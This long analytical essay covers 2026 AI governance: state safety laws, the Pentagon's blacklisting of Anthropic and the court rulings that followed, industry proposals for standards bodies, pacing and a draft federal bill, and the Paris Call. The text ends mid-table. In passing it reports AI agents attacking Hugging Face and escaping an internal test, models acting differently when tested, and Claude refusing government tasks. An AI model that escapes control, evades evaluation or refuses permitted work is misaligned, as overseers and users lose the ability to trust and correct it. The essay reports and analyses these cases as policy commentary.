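When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

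Many in Washington want a single national rule instead. Congress tried and failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, before California enacted SB 53, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the department and Musk's company xAI were both contesting Colorado's AI law. That law mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so a ruling on it would not necessarily determine whether a disclosure law like SB 53 survives.

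The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has fought each of these federal moves since December 2025. It contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. But Congress can override one, and an agency can do so only with power Congress has given it. The administration can also argue in court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, but this takes longer and may fail.

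The most detailed attempt in Congress is a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in return, leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Companies have also proposed national rules, including a draft bill from Anthropic.

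Critics of a national rule sometimes understate the case for it. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and people in Ohio can't vote for the California legislators who decide what its developer must disclose. Regular outside audits would also fill the largest gap in SB 53. But three years is a long time to stop states from acting, since a developer can release several generations of models in that time. The draft would also suspend consumer protections that have little to do with frontier models. Overriding state laws without a comparable replacement would be worse, because developers would return to voluntary commitments and no one could take a company to court under SB 53 for breaking its own framework.

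Congress had not enacted the draft by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democratic gains in the November midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. California's legislators prepared for a federal standard. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

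## The Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop its rules against the military using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". California, by contrast, can sue a developer that breaks its own safety rules.

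### The contract dispute

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but Anthropic's usage policy always ruled out the two uses that later caused the dispute. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance with those limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

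In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and told him on 15 January that Anthropic's proposals came "from our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27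 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

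The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations under two laws

A supply-chain-risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Congress worried mainly about attacks on military computer systems when it created the first of these powers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

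Hegseth relied on two statutes. Each has its own route to court, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Year of the law** | 2010 | 2018 |
| **Who might cause the harm** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
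| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| **What it protects** | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding forces | Agencies' information technology more broadly |
| **Which court reviews it** | A federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
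| **Outcome so far** | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September |

Hegseth's announcement went much further than either law. Under the section 3252 designation, for example, a contractor that writes software for the Pentagon and a supermarket chain could not hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on a national security system. It could still use Claude for the supermarket's software, and could even use Claude under an ordinary licence to help write the military's. Justice Department lawyers accepted these limits on the designation in court, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. Under Hegseth's announcement, the contractor would have had to stop doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions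 could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

### The California ruling

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. To win this claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had said nothing.

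The main evidence about motive was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that a manageable business negotiation had turned into an unacceptable security threat, partly because Anthropic insisted on its terms and partly because it was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers argued that the company's refusal alone would have led to the same result. Lin disagreed because the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years and praised the product, and nobody there had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

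She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under section 3252, that he had acted arbitrarily, and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

Lin's distinction between choosing another supplier and punishing the first one is persuasive. Hegseth had demanded the "any lawful use" clause from every AI supplier in January, which gave him a reason unrelated to speech to stop buying Claude. That reason doesn't explain why he called Anthropic a security threat while his own under secretary was close to signing a contract with it. It also doesn't explain the government's interest in Anthropic's next model, Mythos. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using it in April.

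### The appeals ruling and the dissent

The section 4713 case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

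Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave the statute's words broad dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to provide it. Under this reading, Anthropic fits the definition because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if its intentions are good. The definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

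The majority also relied on past incidents. Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's question made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working.

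These incidents are weaker evidence than they seem. In California, government lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped it solve the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Nobody has shown whether the executive was worried about ethics, legality or Claude's ability to do the job.

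On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. This does not fully answer Lin's finding, because Michael complained in his memorandum about Anthropic criticising the Pentagon during the contract dispute, which is a different kind of speech from campaigning for AI laws.

Both courts can be right about the statutes, because section 3252 requires an "adversary" and section 4713 does not. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted.

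Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Congress must have meant deceptive, subversive acts. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

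Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better. All leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition almost any of them could be a supply-chain risk. The Secretary must still find that a designation is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth choose what it called "a clean break" over a slower inquiry into each use of Claude, which suggests these requirements are not very strict.

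On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. For now, the section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

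### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, wrote the only outside brief that supported the government in the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company that becomes part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He wants the people most accountable to the public to set the terms of war, and he argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

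The general argument for state authority is unusually strong in war, because soldiers need to know that their equipment will work. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack would be better off with a fixed limit known in advance than having to call a supplier, though Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility.

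Anthropic first argues that a seller may decline to provide a product for some uses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it was unhappy with the terms.

The company also argues that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might identify a target, decide that it meets the criteria for an attack and fire without a human decision. A developer is well placed to judge this because it has tested the model. The argument should weaken as models improve, though, and the military can run its own tests. If those tests showed that a later model made fewer mistakes than soldiers, Anthropic would need another reason to refuse.

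Anthropic's argument about surveillance is more political. Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, officials may be allowed to read any one person's public posts, but reading everyone's would once have taken a huge number of analysts. A model could read them all and build a file on each person without breaking the law, because the law was written on the assumption that nobody could do this. Anthropic may be right about this gap, but Congress has to decide whether to close it. A clause in Anthropic's contract restricts only what the government does with Claude.

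The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted it little in practice. But someone would still have had to decide what counts as mass surveillance. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government's own lawyers would interpret the law, whereas under Anthropic's terms the company could accuse the Pentagon of breaking the contract.

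The democratic argument does not clearly favour Hegseth. He adopted the "any lawful use" clause as procurement policy, and Congress had not voted to require AI companies to sell on those terms. If elected representatives should decide how the military uses AI, Congress could pass a law that limits these uses or requires suppliers to allow them.

### Publishing, refusing and controlling

The dispute conflates three acts that give a company very different amounts of power over the government: publishing a view, refusing a sale, and keeping technical control after a sale.

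**Publishing a view** does not restrict the military. Amodei wrote an essay in January about the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and officials could ignore it. His public statement of 26 February put political pressure on them, as newspaper editorials do. But Michael treated Anthropic's behaviour in the press as a reason to call the company a security risk. This is the weakest part of the government's case, and even Thayer defends a company's right to criticise.

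**Refusing a sale** has more effect, because the customer has to do without the product or find another. Selling with conditions is a partial refusal, and Anthropic would supply Claude for most military purposes but not for two. Such a refusal could become overreach if the customer had nowhere else to go, or if a supplier waited until the military depended on its product and then imposed new limits. Neither happened here, since Hegseth said he had many other suppliers and it was the Pentagon that wanted to change the existing terms. If all the leading developers agreed on the same limits, they would come close to making military policy, and Congress would have good reason to intervene.

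Keeping technical control of a model after selling it could be the most serious overreach by a supplier. A supplier that could switch off a model during a battle, or secretly change what it does, would have power over the operation. According to the evidence in California, once Anthropic has delivered a model for military use, it cannot see the users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its two limits were terms of the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

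Anthropic does influence later versions through training, as the appeals court emphasised. The Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", the majority wrote, so it will eventually need a new model that Anthropic has trained. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. If Anthropic openly declares that a model will refuse certain tasks, they can reject that model, so the refusal is more like a condition of sale than a hidden switch.

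Testing is not a complete answer, because models can behave differently when they detect a test. The government's lawyers feared that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Any developer could do this to its model, and according to Lin, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI systems whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic in particular. A company that states its limits openly and offers to help a customer leave gives less reason for distrust than one that hides its limits.

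### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about the issue "just straight up lies". He was writing about a rival that had just won the business his company lost, so his description is not strong evidence about the deal.

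If OpenAI's safety layer can block a user's request, OpenAI has more technical control over the military's use of its model than Anthropic had. OpenAI would also fit the appeals court's definition of a supply-chain risk at least as well. The Pentagon's willingness to accept such a layer would suggest that it objected less to a supplier's control over a model than to a written limit on the Pentagon's own decisions.

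In 2025, Google had withdrawn its public promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, so it had less to defend when Hegseth demanded the new clause. Some Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic in court as individuals. In the California case, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand how the technology could go wrong. Suppliers that want military contracts now have a commercial reason to keep their limits vague or private. If they did, the Pentagon and the public would know less about what the suppliers' models will refuse to do.

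## Company proposals for national rules

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon applied to one customer, which was free to buy from another supplier. Between July and November 2026, the leading AI companies proposed rules that would apply to every developer, including rivals that had no part in writing them. The proposals included a national standards body, a coordinated slowdown and a federal law on when the government may block a model.

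### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a body to test leading AI models before companies release them. He based the idea on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers. He wrote that the funding should "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need world-class engineers and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

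FINRA is a private non-profit corporation, but its power comes from Congress. A 1938 law lets brokers form associations that regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 1983 nearly every firm that trades shares for the public has had to belong to one, which in practice means FINRA. So a broker that FINRA expels usually has to leave the business. Members fund FINRA mainly through compulsory fees.

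Suppose FINRA wants to stop brokers from selling a risky product to retired people. It drafts a rule, and the SEC publishes the draft for anyone to comment on, including small brokers who would lose money. The SEC can then reject the rule. If the rule takes effect and FINRA fines a broker for breaking it, the broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

| | FINRA | The planned AI body |
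|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Federal law makes brokers join | None unless Congress passes a law |
| **Money** | Compulsory fees from members | Mostly from industry |
| **Supervision** | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None agreed |

So far the AI plan resembles FINRA only in its source of money, which is risky without the other two features. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and none of them can leave it short of money by quitting. If three laboratories each paid 30% of an AI body's budget, any one of them could respond to a bad test result by threatening to withdraw its share. A compulsory fee set by law would remove that threat.

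OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the talks began before that month's public argument about slowing AI down. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to bring outside evaluators into their development teams. Elon Musk suggested that American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test one another's models.

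Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change what companies do. She wants agreed measurements, a way to tell others when a model fails, and a duty to fix the fault. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that ignores its findings, but an AI body without legal authority could only publish its results, and would need its members' prior agreement to do so.

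### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was his alarm at how OpenAI's agents had worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

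His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies.

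Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors work for the state, which can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only report what it finds. The comparison will hold only if a government gives someone the power to act on the reports.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the call to slow down. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", but on 29 September he and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering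 giving it legal force.

At the end of November, alongside Anthropic's own delay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced development more generally. The proposal goes much further than the bill Anthropic had drafted about a month earlier.

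### Whether companies need an antitrust exemption

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can usually agree on how to test a product, as long as the process is open and they don't use it to shut out a rival. An agreement to improve their products more slowly looks much more like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

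The example of the two competing firms shows why enforcers would be suspicious. Each firm earned 5 when both were careless and 3 when both spent 2 on precautions. But a slowdown also saves money. Suppose each firm's costs include 4 for the race to build its next model, and both agree to cut that to 1. Each saves 3 and spends 2 on precautions, so its profit rises from 5 to 6. If both quietly skip the precautions, each firm's profit rises to 8. Without checking the precautions, an outsider could not tell whether such an agreement protects the public or cheats it.

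*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington. Hanley and Rao are right to doubt that companies need a broad exemption. Competitors can already share warnings about dangerous abilities at little legal risk, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a particular plan. If Congress itself limited the pace of AI development, companies could obey the limit without agreeing among themselves, so they would not be conspiring under antitrust law.

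An agreement on the pace of AI development before Congress acts is a harder case, because antitrust law does pose a problem for the companies, whatever their motives. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already offers a narrow solution. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under an agreement that the government sponsors and the Attorney General approves for a fixed period. Officials used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Using it for AI would bring government officials into the companies' discussions, although those officials would work for a president who has called the danger a hoax.

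### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under its terms, officials could halt a release, or stop people from using a model, only when there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause over $1 billion in damage or would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

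Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. If they found a risk covered by the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A judge in Washington could then halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The bill would also override some state AI laws.

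In a hypothetical case, a model is due for release next week, and evaluators find that ordinary users could make it break into software that 500 hospitals rely on. Recovery would cost each hospital $3 million, or $1.5 billion in total. Because the cause is a cyberattack and the danger is imminent, the government could try to block the release. If only 300 hospitals used the software, the damage would be $900 million, and the government could act only if the attack was also likely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 patients.

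Suppose millions of people will use another model for medical advice, and evaluators expect its mistakes about drug doses to kill 200 of them. That is four times the number in the bill, but the government could not use this power because the deaths would not come from any of the three listed causes. It might have other powers, such as those over medical devices, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* argues that the bill would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

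The word "imminent" may matter more than either number. Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and that he was more afraid of what a similar group of agents could do in 6 to 12 months. A judge might well decide that a danger six months away is not imminent. In that case the government could not have blocked the models behind the attack, which helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. The reported wording also sets no probability threshold, so a judge would have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic counts as a risk of killing more than 50 people.

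Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that some critics called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. But any law that lets officials block a product needs a threshold, and a public number is easier to dispute than an official's private judgement. A better objection is that Anthropic's bill uses its figures of $1 billion and 50 people to limit when the government may act, while California's SB 53 uses the same figures to determine which dangers a company must write about. A threshold that is reasonable for requiring a report can be much too high for blocking a release.

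Anthropic also has a direct interest in limiting the government's power. In June it had to switch off two models after the Commerce Department issued an order that the public could not read. A published test and a hearing before a judge would protect Anthropic, its competitors and its customers from another order like that, if the bill also covers export controls. Companies often ask for rules that benefit both themselves and the public, but legislators should look closely at which parts benefit only the companies.

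One such part would let developers pay the people who evaluate them, so long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this problem among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, checked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors falsely reported compliance far less often, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The study cannot show which change mattered most, but Congress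 could copy them all by having the Commerce Department assign evaluators and collect the fees.

Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, objects to the secrecy and to the discretion the bill would leave to laboratories. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the bill represents proposals the company had openly advocated since June in its Advanced AI Framework. This answers the objection only in part, because critics could already debate the general policy, but not a word like "imminent" or the clause on payment until somebody leaked the text. Anthropic had no obligation to publish its draft, and companies often give legislators drafts in private. But publishing it would have had little downside and would have let people find its faults sooner.

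### Whose interests the rules would serve

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. He wants readers to take Amodei's warnings "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

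Amodei can reply that he asked governments to make the rules compulsory, not to trust him. That answers the charge of self-policing, but his company could still gain from the rules it proposes. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who was writing them, who could take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reported.

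The proposals would hurt small companies in some ways and help them in others. If testing and audits cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it and a company with $500 million would spend 10%, which would entrench the leaders. A speed limit on the most advanced models would have the opposite effect, because it would hold back the leaders while others catch up. Legislators can reduce the harm to small developers by exempting less capable models and charging fees in proportion to revenue, while keeping the limits on the most advanced models.

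Chinese officials and commentators saw the proposal as an attempt to protect American dominance. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the analyst Zhang Xiaorong as saying that the leaders want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. It notes that Amodei's essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans to sell shares became public, and that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, also called the proposal regulatory capture.

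Anthropic has since delayed its next model, which weakens the complaint that it would not slow its own development. But Amodei's own essay gives China stronger grounds to object. He writes that coordinated pacing would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he also supports continued controls on exports of advanced chips to China. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan asks China to accept a limit while staying behind.

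The Chinese criticism has weaknesses too. Global Times praises Chinese open-weight models in the same article, so it is also defending an industry. Its objection that compulsory testing shuts out small firms would apply equally to China's own filing system. On the day of Guo's statement, China's standards committee published a framework that warned of AI improving itself and escaping human control, which is close to what Amodei fears. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting the standards. That is an objection to how Amodei would organise the talks, so Beijing could still agree with him about the danger.

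### An independent board or a federal agency

On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, treats the post as a warning about any new federal regulator. He argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune wants an office that can block releases, and the Treasury wants a "FINRA for AI" that would report to a Treasury official. Gadinis writes that the president could fire the person in charge of each.

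The decision also affects FINRA itself, because the SEC, which supervises it, is one of those agencies. An AI body that copied FINRA exactly would therefore be only as independent of the president as the SEC is. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that this is a practical concern.

Gadinis would rather have an independent board write the standard and a body of auditors check each laboratory against it. His model is international accounting. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write accounting standards, and it operated as a club for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its members worked full-time, gave up their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board,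 but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

This history is better evidence that a private body can draft rules than that it can be independent of the state. The club reformed because a government agency refused to accept its rules, and companies follow the standards because governments require them to. Governments have also pressed the board to change its rules. In October 2008, when European banks were in trouble, European officials pushed it to relax a rule on how banks valued their assets, and it did so without its usual public consultation. A board that answered to regulators in several countries would still be harder for one president to control than an office in the Treasury.

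The comparison also fails for decisions about acceptable risk. An accounting board decides how companies should measure profit, which accountants understand better than voters do. Congress should decide how likely a model may be to kill people, and could then leave the AI board to write the tests.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, and based much of it on product-safety law. Gadinis therefore overstates his case when he writes that the Act copied the companies' own system "almost intact". His claim fits the later code of practice better. It also matters for the politics of the American proposals, because if companies already have a detailed system, the first draft of any law is likely to include it.

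### The Paris Call

On 9 November, governments and companies signed a joint declaration on AI safety at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, including France, Canada, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. The declaration remained open to other signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, for a total of nine states and nine companies.

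The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". They accept that public authorities decide which standards count, though "recognized" leaves room for private bodies to write them. The promise has some substance in Europe, where the Commission has assessed the code of practice as adequate, but much less in the United States, where the federal government has not set a comparable standard.

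They also promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods that keep pace with the models. By signing, OpenAI, which had already endorsed the national bill, also supported international technical standards. Governments and companies are to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a format that lets others compare them. This could be the most useful of the promises, since companies currently choose their own tests and baselines.

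Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise covers the kind of internal test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, but not open weights that users have already downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing the safeguards from such models, but do not say how to address it. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

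Qualifications weaken the declaration's commitments. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets each company decide when it is appropriate. Governments and companies will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents, but they have not agreed to create one. The declaration sets no deadlines, penalties or common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

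The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The most serious gap is the absence of the United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries. Google's absence is also awkward for the planned standards body, because a Google executive first suggested it. But a company can have good reasons not to sign a vague text, and the signatories have so far committed to little that Google could be accused of avoiding.

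### When lobbying becomes overreach

All these proposals would affect people who did not write them. Companies have a right to ask for laws, and legislators need to hear from the people who build the models. To tell when a company has gone beyond asking, it helps to look at who drafts a rule, who decides whether it takes effect and who can object beforehand.

| Proposal | Who drafts | Who decides | Who can object first |
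|---|---|---|---|
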